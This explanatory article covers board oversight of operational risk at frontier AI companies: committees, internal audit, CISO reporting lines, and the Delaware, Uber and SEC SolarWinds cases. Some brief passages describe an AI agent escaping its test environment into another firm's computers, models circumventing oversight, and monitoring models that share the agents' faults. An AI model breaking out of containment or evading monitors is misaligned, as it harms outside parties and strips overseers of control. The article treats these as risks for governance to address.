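# How boards oversee operational risk at frontier AI companies: committees, auditors and the security chief

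## What a board can know about daily operations

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each answers to a board of directors (for Google DeepMind, the board of its parent company, Alphabet), a small group that appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is legally responsible for overseeing everything else, which includes most of what happens at the company. On an ordinary day, engineers start training runs, change who can log in to which servers, publish software updates and test unfinished models, all with no director present. Banks and airlines had the same difficulty overseeing daily work long before AI companies existed, and much of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

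### Operational risk

The usual definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. Its guidance, available in Better Regulation's *Principles for the management of operational risk* (2011), defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. This includes legal risk but not strategic risk. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If too few customers pay for that computing, the loss is strategic, whereas a loss is operational if an employee misconfigures one of the servers and a stranger copies customer data from it. Banks count only their own losses, but a failure at an AI company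 can hurt people who have never dealt with it, so for these companies the term must also cover harm to outsiders.

Three invented cases show the range of operational failures. In a security failure, an intruder phones the help desk, pretends to be an engineer who has lost a phone, gets a new login and copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model). In a release error, an engineer preparing a software update leaves a folder of internal source code in the package, and thousands of customers download it before anyone notices. Such errors fall under release engineering, the work of building, packaging, checking, publishing and, if needed, withdrawing software or a model. In a late incident report, an AI agent under test gets out of its test environment and into another firm's computers. The team shuts it down and considers the matter closed, and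 the directors hear about it five weeks later from a journalist.

The damage in the last case may be slight. The failure was in incident response, which is how a company detects, contains, investigates and reports a breach, and particularly in escalation, which is passing bad news up to someone with the authority to act. An operational control (a rule, check or technical barrier to prevent or catch a failure) might have helped in each case. The controls could have been a call back to the engineer's known number, an automatic scan of the package, and a rule that staff report any intrusion into another company to a director within a day.

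Unlike most products, an AI model can harm outsiders before its release, so a board that reviews only launches can miss some of the danger. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably during development and go undetected, and that thieves might steal a model's weights before release. Developers also use unreleased models internally to write code and operate software tools, where a fault in the model's behaviour can affect live computer systems.

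Anthropic told investors about this risk in its *Form S-1* (2026), dated October 26, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways, including by taking harmful actions", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, as Hindustan Times reported. Lawyers draft such warnings broadly because leaving out a risk can bring a lawsuit, so the warning alone would prove little, but the incidents are stronger evidence. They also mean that directors who first look closely at a model when asked to approve its launch may be months late.

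### What reaches the directors

A board sets a company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. Most directors do this part-time. The two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the prospectus. Part-time directors can't follow a company day by day, and boards typically hold regular meetings only a few times a year, with extra calls for urgent matters. The better reason for directors to keep their distance is that if they met every week to settle operational matters, they would soon be managing the company, with nobody left to judge the managers.

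Directors know mostly what executives tell them. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives run the risky activities and have the information. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. His example is OpenAI in November 2023, when directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of them then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett is cautious about these accounts and finds it hard to say whether better reporting would have changed anything. Still, directors who distrusted their chief executive would have needed another source inside the company, whether or not their distrust was justified.

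Information can get lost on its way to the board without anyone lying. An engineer's worry may become a line in a team lead's summary, then an amber square on a chart, and the square may be green by the time the chart reaches the board. Two departments may also each know only half of the story. The Institute of Internal Auditors warned directors in its newsletter for boards, *Tone at the Top* (2026), that company-wide risks are harder to detect when information stays inside separate departments. The newsletter cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software. About 60% said their organisations had not started to combine their risk reporting or were at an early stage, and 9% described a mature system.

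Directors have a duty of oversight under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. They must try in good faith to have a reporting system and must heed its warnings, so they can't simply plead that nobody told them.

Boards have little time, so they divide the work among committees of a few directors each. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the internal controls and the auditors. Its members are independent directors, who have no job at the company or other ties that would compromise their judgement. A risk or safety committee oversees dangers that don't show up in the accounts. At an AI company, its work includes overseeing model testing, the security of model weights and release decisions. Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found that the frontier developers did not seem to have a risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function,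 though he allowed that they might have had them under other names or kept them private. This has since changed in part, as Anthropic has a safety and risk committee.

When a board has both a safety committee and an audit committee, some risks fall under both. A theft of model weights is a security matter, so it might go to the safety committee, but it is also a breakdown of internal controls, which the audit committee oversees. Unless the board has written down which committee is responsible, each can reasonably assume the other is handling it. A committee that meets more often than the full board still depends on the same executives for its reports, which is why companies have internal audit.

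### Internal audit and the three lines

Internal audit is a team of employees who test the company's controls and report to the board, usually through the audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work they test. Its head is often called the chief audit executive. (External auditors come from an accounting firm and check the company's financial statements.) Schuett distinguishes the chief audit executive from the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the risk officer, for instance by reporting that the method for estimating risks is flawed.

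In his proposal, an AI developer's internal auditors would check whether its tests for dangerous capabilities leave out whole categories, and whether the people who built the model also run the tests and interpret the results. He notes that they often do during training, and that researchers under pressure to ship may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Auditors would also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at a given level of capability. Pausing work because safeguards are inadequate is expensive, so everyone involved has a motive to find them adequate. An auditor who sits in on the meetings, interviews staff and reads the documents has less motive to do so.

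The IIA's three lines model divides the work of managing risk. Those who run an activity control its risks, specialists support, monitor and challenge them, and internal audit gives the board an independent opinion on the work of both. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), it published the first version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", revised it in 2020 and replaced it on July 8, 2026 with a version written mainly for boards.

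At an AI company, the research and product teams are the first line of defense. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposes making the leader of each research project responsible for its risks, with final responsibility held by an executive such as the chief technology officer. Security, safety and compliance staff are the second line, and internal audit is the third.

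Real departments don't divide neatly into first and second lines. Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, asks in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* where information security belongs under the 2026 wording. Security staff do first-line work when they design and run controls, such as the login system, and second-line work when they advise and challenge everyone else. Safety researchers also do both if they train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then report on how well it refuses. In 2022, Schuett thought companies should arguably not give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because such teams rarely see managing risk as their job.

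Sorting by task seems more useful than sorting by department. The board should not rely only on whoever operates a control to learn whether it works. Marks doubts that the revised model changes any decision a board makes, but it could help a safety committee decide which reports need a second opinion.

There is little evidence that the three lines of defence model reduces risk. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of its effect on risk. The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics add that auditors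 often arrive too late or side with management, and that several layers of checking can lead everyone to assume that someone else is in charge. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which has an interest in promoting internal audit, notes that not every organisation is obliged to have it.

### Administrative and functional reporting

A board can't rely much on an auditor whose boss can cancel the audit, so the profession gives the audit chief two reporting lines. The administrative line runs to a senior executive, preferably the chief executive, and covers day-to-day management, including office arrangements, personnel matters and expenses. The functional line runs to the board, which approves the audit plan and budget, receives the results, judges the audit chief's performance and decides on appointment and removal. *Core Workflows and Decision Points*, Open Exam Prep's study guide for the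 profession's exams, describes this division. It fits the IIA's standards, under which the audit chief needs direct and unrestricted access to the board and can get it through dual reporting.

A company can extend the same arrangement to its chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for security, although the IIA's rules cover only auditors. Suppose an AI company's CISO works for the chief technology officer, who sets priorities, runs the weekly meetings and approves holidays. The board's safety committee must approve the CISO's pay, the CISO's removal and the yearly plan of security audits. This year's plan calls for outside specialists to try to steal a model's weights in May, while the model is still in training. The chief technology officer wants to launch the model in June and postpone the exercise until autumn.

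If the CISO has only an administrative line to the technology chief, the technology chief can order a test delayed. A CISO who objects risks a bonus and perhaps a job, and the directors see a launch on schedule without learning that a test is missing. If the CISO also has a functional line to the committee, the technology chief needs the committee's consent to change the plan, so the committee learns of the disagreement. It may well agree to the delay, but it will know that a test is being postponed. If the technology chief later wants to cut the CISO's pay, the same directors will want to know why.

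The protection has gaps. The technology chief can still move the best security engineers to another team, so the budget matters as much as the plan. Requiring the board's consent to change the CISO's pay or remove them doesn't let the CISO stop a launch. Only a rule about launches can do that. And because the CISO runs many of the controls the board is asking about, a direct line to the board gives directors earlier news, not an independent assessment.

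A functional reporting line also works badly if the technology chief attends every conversation. Boards can avoid this with an executive session, in which directors meet an officer or auditor without the rest of management. It works best as a fixed item at every meeting. If a CISO has to request a private talk, the request itself implies an accusation, and the technology chief will hear of it. A talk held every quarter, whether or not there is anything to discuss, doesn't carry that implication.

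### Three questions for any company

The first questions about a company are who is responsible for a given risk and what they can stop. "Oversees security" in a committee's charter may mean that its members receive a presentation, that management must consult them, or that a model cannot be released until they agree. A committee may also have the power to block a public launch but not a training run or the internal use of a model, which leaves it no control over the period before release.

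Another question is whether the security chief can speak to directors without management present. Even if the rules allow this, one would still need to know how often they meet, whether they have actually spoken privately, and who decides the security chief's pay.

Under the IIA's earlier standards, an internal audit charter authorises access to the records, staff and physical property that an audit needs. At an AI company, those records would include logs of what models did during training and internal use, and staff's first messages about an incident. External auditors usually get less access. Schuett observes that they may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive research with them, and that their audits tend to be snapshots. One attempt to get round these limits is to use an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to its systems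 and staff. An auditor who receives only the finished incident report can check that it is consistent with itself, but needs the logs to find out whether it left something out.

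## What courts have asked of boards: Blue Bell, Boeing and SolarWinds

Shareholders who believe that a board ignored a danger can sue its directors. The rulings are the nearest thing to a legal standard for how boards should oversee daily operations. The leading ones come from Delaware, where most of the big American AI developers are incorporated. They concern makers of ice cream, aircraft and software, but the situation is similar to that of AI developers, since a failure inside each company reached customers through its main product.

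### Two ways to breach the duty

The oversight duty goes back to a 1996 opinion by Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The case involved Caremark, a health care company. Allen left the design of a board's reporting system to the directors' judgement and didn't expect them to know every detail of a large business.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court built on his opinion and described two ways to breach the duty. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) restated them in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell case. Directors can fail completely to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring "red flags" (specific warnings of serious trouble). The directors in *Stone* had done neither. Their bank paid $50 million in fines after employees broke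 a law against money laundering, but the board had approved procedures, put staff in charge of them and received periodic reports.

In both kinds of breach, shareholders must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The test is this demanding because many companies' charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. Delaware law doesn't let a charter do the same for bad faith, which the courts treat as disloyalty to the company. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

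Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholders must first show that at least half the directors couldn't make that decision impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Judges decide this before trial, taking the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The rulings on Blue Bell, Boeing and SolarWinds all come from this stage. They show which facts are enough for a case to proceed, and none of them found a director liable.

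In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, in a case against the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. An officer's duty mostly covers the officer's own area, which for a CISO is security. A CISO who knowingly fails to act on evidence of a serious breach could therefore be personally liable.

### Boards with no system: Blue Bell and the 737 MAX

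Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had an outbreak of listeria bacteria in early 2015. Eight adults fell ill and three of them died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its staff. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

Blue Bell's managers had years of warnings. From 2009 onwards, inspectors reported dripping condensation, standing water and, on one visit, a spider's web near the ingredients. Five tests for listeria came back positive in 2013, and ten in 2014. According to the shareholders, who had obtained the board's minutes, the directors heard none of this. The only mention of food safety before the recall was in September 2014, when an executive told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board didn't discuss listeria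 when it met on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of positive samples. It first did so on February 25, two days after the first recall. A month later, as health officials linked the ice cream to illnesses in Kansas, the directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and managers who regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholders were really complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. Strine pointed to three things that the board lacked:

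- a committee responsible for food safety
- a protocol requiring managers to report food safety problems to the board
- a schedule for the board to discuss food safety regularly, such as every quarter

In Chief Justice Strine's view, the manuals and inspections showed only that managers were following the rules, and the inspection results went to managers rather than the board. Briefings on "operational issues" didn't help the directors' case either, because managers discuss some operational issue at almost any board meeting. Blue Bell made essentially one product, so food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make some effort to stay informed about it.

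A director without a job at the company may still be too close to its managers. Strine also held that there was reason to doubt whether Blue Bell's former finance chief, by then a director, could judge impartially whether to sue the chief executive. The director had spent 28 years at Blue Bell and owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Strine doubted his impartiality even though he had once voted against the chief executive.

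Boeing's board had much the same gaps. Two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reported that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, namely that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between the crashes. Zurn found that no committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, that the board didn't discuss it regularly, and that no protocol required managers to bring safety problems to the directors.

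She dismissed the claims against individual executives. Fortune (2021) reported that she acknowledged the main victims were the passengers and their families, but said corporate law recognises another set of victims, "Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders". The families can sue under other laws. The oversight duty exists to protect the company, so it benefits people outside only as far as their safety and the company's interests coincide.

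The directors settled. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a later ruling on the same company, lists the terms. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to:

- create a committee of independent directors, the Aerospace Safety Committee, to oversee product safety
- create an internal safety organisation that reports to both the chief engineer and that committee
- require regular safety reporting to the committee and the board
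- have at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety
- separate the posts of chief executive and board chair

Boeing's internal safety organisation reports to directors as well as management, much as an audit chief does. A victory in court would have brought Boeing damages, but it probably would not have led to such detailed changes to the board.

### Boards with a system: SolarWinds and the door plug

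SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks, and its main product, Orion, needs access to its customers' systems. According to the shareholders, as early as January 2019 Russian hackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid malicious code in routine updates, which customers then installed. This is called a supply chain attack because it reaches its targets through a supplier they trust. It affected up to 18,000 customers, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value after the news came out in December 2020. The SEC later sued the company and its CISO.

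Unlike Blue Bell, SolarWinds had board committees responsible for the relevant risk. Its audit committee and its nominating and corporate governance committee, which usually deals with choosing directors, were both supposed to discuss cyber and data security with management. The governance committee heard a security briefing in February 2019, learned that the company had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018, and added cybersecurity to its charter two months later. It listed a possible follow-up meeting for the next January, but nobody scheduled it. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack, and neither committee reported to it on the subject.

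In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the shareholders' claim. He found no law that the company had broken. The SEC had issued guidance about disclosing cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a security guide, but neither set binding rules for managing security. He also found that the company had a reporting system, though he called it "subpar", because both committees were real and one had discussed cybersecurity.

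The shareholders also pointed to red flags. An in-house security strategist had warned executives in 2017 and then resigned, and the company had used the password "solarwinds123" until an outsider reported it in November 2019. But the shareholders didn't claim that either problem had reached the directors, and Glasscock reasoned that directors couldn't have ignored in bad faith what they didn't know. He thought the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight, and that a prudent director might have worried about hearing nothing for two years. But he considered the failure to ask carelessness, which the company's charter excused. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a short order that adopted his reasons (*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, 2023).

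This result is awkward because a weak reporting system kept the warnings from the directors, and their ignorance then protected them. The two committees' roles also largely overlapped, and neither took charge. The ruling therefore shows how little a board must do to avoid liability, and it would be a poor guide to designing oversight.

Boeing's second case tested a much stronger system. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and hadn't put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers kept no record of removing the bolts, and they closed the plug without a quality inspection.

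This time the board had substantial evidence of oversight to show the court. The Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Directors were supposed to receive reports of significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. They had also heard about inexperienced workers, defective parts from the fuselage supplier and missing manufacturing records, along with management's plans to fix these problems. The safety committee met within a day of the blowout, and some of its members later joined a factory inspection.

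On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's directors and 13 officers, which shows that a board can meet its duty even when the factory sends out an aircraft with missing bolts. Delaware law presumes that directors respond to warnings in good faith, and in her view none of the reports had revealed continuing violations of the law or a risk of serious harm that obliged the board to act. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the shareholders accused the board of putting the schedule first, but Zurn noted that it had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

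### What carries over to AI companies

The safety of AI models would very likely count as mission critical at a company whose main business is selling them, as food safety did at Blue Bell. Security probably would too, since Glasscock used the same term for cybersecurity at online service providers. Applying the Blue Bell list would mean having a committee responsible for the security and release of models, a rule about which incidents managers must report to it, and a fixed place on the agenda. SolarWinds suggests that the committee should also report regularly to the full board, though the court didn't insist on it.

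Whether poor security breaks any law is less clear. Delaware judges distinguish legal risk from business risk. How much to spend on security is normally a business decision, and judges are reluctant to second-guess such decisions after something has gone wrong. Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for ignoring a business risk, but he knew of no Delaware case with that outcome. On this view, if a thief stole a model's weights from a company with mediocre security, the directors would probably not be liable.

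New laws on AI could change this by turning safety practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026*, the duties include:

- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- having internal governance practices to make sure that these processes are carried out
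- managing catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its own models, including a model's circumvention of oversight
- reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and telling an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

A company that quietly stopped following its framework might therefore be breaking the law, whereas SolarWinds had only managed a risk badly. Shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew, or had made no effort to find out. Developers also write their own frameworks, so a company can limit what counts as a violation by promising less.

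The SolarWinds ruling may also protect directors less when the AI model does the damage. Glasscock doubted that a board was closely enough connected to a crime committed by outsiders to be liable for it. Hackers attacked SolarWinds, but if a company's own AI agent breaks into another firm's computers during a test, the company is the source of the intrusion, and its directors could hardly describe it as only the victim. Whether the company has broken the law is unsettled and might depend on what its staff intended or knew.

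Earlier warnings would matter too. In SolarWinds, shareholders argued that general warnings about hacking in the industry were red flags, and the court disagreed. By the same reasoning, a prospectus statement that models may behave dangerously would probably not count as a red flag. A report to the board that the company's own agent had escaped from a test would be much more specific. If the directors did nothing and another agent escaped in the same way, their position would start to resemble that of Boeing's board between the two crashes.

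Legal writers have begun to apply the duty to AI, though often to companies that use it rather than build it. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty applies once AI becomes one of the systems a company uses to manage its material risks. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* is closer to the work of frontier developers because it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve AI systems. It argues that boards of companies deploying such systems are already exposed to liability under *Caremark* and *Marchand*, though this is a prediction about how courts would rule.

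AI can also be part of the reporting system, for example if a company uses a model to read its agents' logs and flag suspicious behaviour. Matera (2026) writes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that directors may rely on such a system in good faith, as they may on a competent expert, but not blindly. Courts would ask whether the directors had tried to understand its role, whether anyone checked it periodically and whether its alerts went to people who could act. AI companies may need to be especially careful, because the monitoring model may share the agents' faults.

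Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations. Under Delaware's statute, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This protects directors legally if they delay a profitable model on safety grounds. Outsiders have little power to force a delay, because the statute creates no duty to the public at large and only shareholders can sue over the balance. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, so such a suit is much easier to bring once a company goes public. But unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who strikes the balance badly has not acted in bad faith under the clause that excuses directors from damages.

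Public benefit status might still matter indirectly. If a company's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly, its directors would find it hard to argue in an oversight suit that safety was a side issue.

### Does the duty reward paperwork?

Arguably, the duty mostly teaches boards to keep good records. Strine said he was examining only whether the board had tried to have a system, not whether an existing one had worked. SolarWinds' directors won after one committee briefing and a change to a charter. After the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal advised directors to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders who demand the records (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Few boards have to defend those records at trial. The Meta case, which reached trial in July 2025, was perhaps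 the first Delaware trial of an oversight claim against a public company's directors, Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Part of the defence of the courts' approach is that judges are badly placed to do more. After a disaster, almost any system looks inadequate, and directors who feared paying for every accident might become too cautious or refuse to serve. Records can also hurt the people who keep them, because minutes that show a specific warning and no response are what shareholders need to prove the second kind of breach. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, call the board record both the plaintiff's main means of attack and the company's main protection. Paperwork can also improve oversight itself. If Blue Bell had required managers to send every positive listeria test to the board, the directors would have had ten occasions to ask questions in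 2014.

These replies show that a reporting system is worth having, but they don't fully answer the objection. Because specific warnings expose directors to lawsuits, lawyers and managers have a reason to keep reports general. Extending the duty to officers helps a little, since an officer who knowingly hides a serious problem now also risks liability. Boards can do more by listing events that managers must report by a set deadline, such as any unauthorised access to model weights or any agent that leaves its test environment. Managers then have less room to decide that an incident isn't important enough to report.

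## The security chief's line to the board: Uber, Microsoft and the SEC's SolarWinds case

A rule that certain incidents must be reported to the board by a deadline depends on the person who hears of them first. That is usually the security chief, who often also runs the controls that failed. At Uber, the security chief and the chief executive knew of a large breach in late 2016, but the public learned of it a year later.

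### Uber: who knew about the breach

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in April 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was starting to investigate a 2014 breach. A hacker had found a login key in code posted publicly on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and used it to download drivers' personal data from Uber's cloud storage. Sullivan supervised Uber's answers to the FTC and testified under oath on November 4, 2016.

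Ten days later, hackers emailed Sullivan that they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money. They had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and copied records on about 57 million users, along with some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The data was unencrypted, which contradicted what Uber had told the FTC about its storage. *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, described trial evidence that Sullivan told a subordinate they "can't let this get out" and that the story outside the security group was to be that the investigation didn't exist.

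Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin that December, although they had refused to give their real names. It treated the payment as part of its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. Treating the incident as a routine bounty payment, rather than a data theft to be reported to a regulator, affected who would hear of it.

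Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, and Craig Clark, an in-house lawyer, learned of the breach in November 2016. Sullivan was Clark's direct supervisor, the ABA Journal's *Uber ousts in-house counsel who suppressed information about 2016 data breach* noted, so Clark was badly placed to object. Sullivan was himself deputy general counsel by then. Judge Margaret McKeown (2025) wrote for the appeal court in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that he nevertheless kept the matter from the general counsel, while claiming to other employees that he had told the general counsel.

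Kalanick didn't inform the board, according to people familiar with the events whom BusinessDay cited. A board committee later concluded that neither he nor the general counsel had taken part in the decision to keep quiet, according to one unnamed person in *Uber Paid Hackers $100,000 to Keep Secret a Massive Data Breach* (2017), a Reuters story in Fortune. In August 2017 the FTC announced a settlement with Uber over its data security without knowing about a second breach.

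The board hired an outside law firm to examine the security team's activities, and the firm discovered the concealed hack, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Carrier Management (2017). Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick, asked Sullivan what had happened. Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded no data, and he left out how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth that November, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew its settlement and prepared a stricter one.

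In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing of a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026, as its *Order List* (2026) records.

Two of Sullivan's arguments on appeal matter to other security chiefs. He claimed that the agreement with the hackers had turned their intrusion into authorised research, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown answered that access must be authorised when it happens, since otherwise a thief could demand retroactive immunity along with the ransom. Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The court didn't need to decide this, because Uber had such a duty and the jury must have found that he wilfully caused Uber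 to breach it. He objected that he had told the chief executive. McKeown replied in a footnote that this didn't cover everything he had allegedly withheld and had no support in law. It follows that a security chief who helps to conceal information from a regulator can't rely on having told the chief executive as a defence.

### What a direct line would have changed

A functional reporting line to Uber's audit committee, with a private session every quarter, would not have made Sullivan candid. He misled a new chief executive who asked him directly, and prosecutors said he also lied to the outside lawyers, so he could have met alone with the directors and not mentioned the breach.

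But the directors could have asked him the obvious question of whether anything like the 2014 breach had happened again. To keep the secret, he would have had to lie to the people who decided on his pay and removal, which is harder than not raising a subject. A written rule that executives must report any large theft of data to the committee would also have bound Kalanick, so keeping the secret would have required both men to break the rule, each knowing that the other might report the theft.

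Internal auditors might have found the payment on their own, since a routine check of bug bounty payments would have turned up $100,000 paid in bitcoin to people whose names Uber didn't know. The law firm's inquiry didn't depend on Sullivan's account either, because the directors had sent in outsiders. A direct line to the board helps a security chief who wants to be heard, but the board also needs somebody else with access to the records in case the chief withholds information.

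The line to the board could also have helped Sullivan if he had wanted to use it. When only a security chief and a chief executive know about a breach, both may see disclosure as a threat to their jobs. Independent directors have less at stake, and they can order a report to the regulator over the chief executive's objection.

### SolarWinds: the gap between warnings and public statements

Sullivan's offence was hiding a breach, while the SEC's case against Timothy Brown, the CISO of SolarWinds, concerned what the company had told investors before one. In October 2023, almost three years after the attack on SolarWinds' Orion software was discovered, the SEC sued the company and Brown for fraud and internal control failures. It accused them of overstating the company's security practices and understating or hiding known risks (The Hacker News, 2025).

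The SEC's main evidence was the "Security Statement", a page on the company's website that described sound practices for passwords, access and software development. The SEC contrasted it with internal documents. In a 2018 presentation that Brown received, an engineer warned that the remote access set-up was insecure and that an intruder could exploit it unnoticed. In his own slides that year, Brown described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable. According to the SEC, customers and investors were reading the reassuring Security Statement at the time.

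In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Part of his ruling concerned the internal accounting controls that American law requires of listed companies, which must, among other things, give reasonable assurance that people get access to company assets only with management's permission. The SEC argued that source code and software products are assets, so the law also covers the controls that protect them from hackers. Engelmayer disagreed, holding that the word "accounting" limits the requirement to controls over financial records and transactions. On this reading, a listed AI company could protect its model weights poorly without breaching the accounting control rules.

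Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's claim that SolarWinds' system for disclosing incidents was defective. Under the company's plan, staff scored each incident for severity, and serious ones went to top executives, who would decide whether to tell investors. In 2020 staff gave low scores to two incidents at customers that later turned out to belong to the same attack. Engelmayer thought that misjudging some incidents didn't show that the system itself was defective. His view is reasonable as law, but a reporting threshold that depends on an early estimate of severity will miss the incidents that staff understand least. This is another reason for a board to list reportable events by type.

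The claims over the Security Statement survived, including those against Brown personally. Engelmayer found it plausible that Brown knew the statement was misleading or was reckless in not knowing. A claim that Brown had taken part in a fraudulent scheme also survived, because he had allegedly spread and promoted the statement, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The judge treated the company's other statements before the attack as too vague to mislead anyone.

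In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, and on November 20 the SEC dropped the suit before it reached trial. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, observed that the filing doesn't address what may have changed in between. The dismissal is "with prejudice", so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. But the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes it as an exercise of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

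The dismissal ended Brown's case but did not make CISOs in general much safer. Engelmayer's ruling still stands, but other judges are free to disagree with it, and it allowed a fraud claim against a CISO to go ahead. Future SEC commissioners could bring a similar suit against someone else. Still, the personal risk is fairly well defined, since neither Sullivan nor Brown faced liability simply because hackers got in. Sullivan concealed a breach from a regulator, and the SEC accused Brown of vouching for security that he knew was weak.

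The SEC proposed to use the slides to prove what Brown knew, so his candour inside the company became evidence against him. CISOs would be wrong to stop writing warnings down to protect themselves, because a warning only becomes evidence of fraud if someone also makes a misleading public statement. The remedy is to correct the statement, but a CISO often can't do this alone, as marketing, the lawyers and the chief executive all have a say in what a company publishes. If they refuse, the natural place to appeal is the audit committee, which oversees what the company tells investors.

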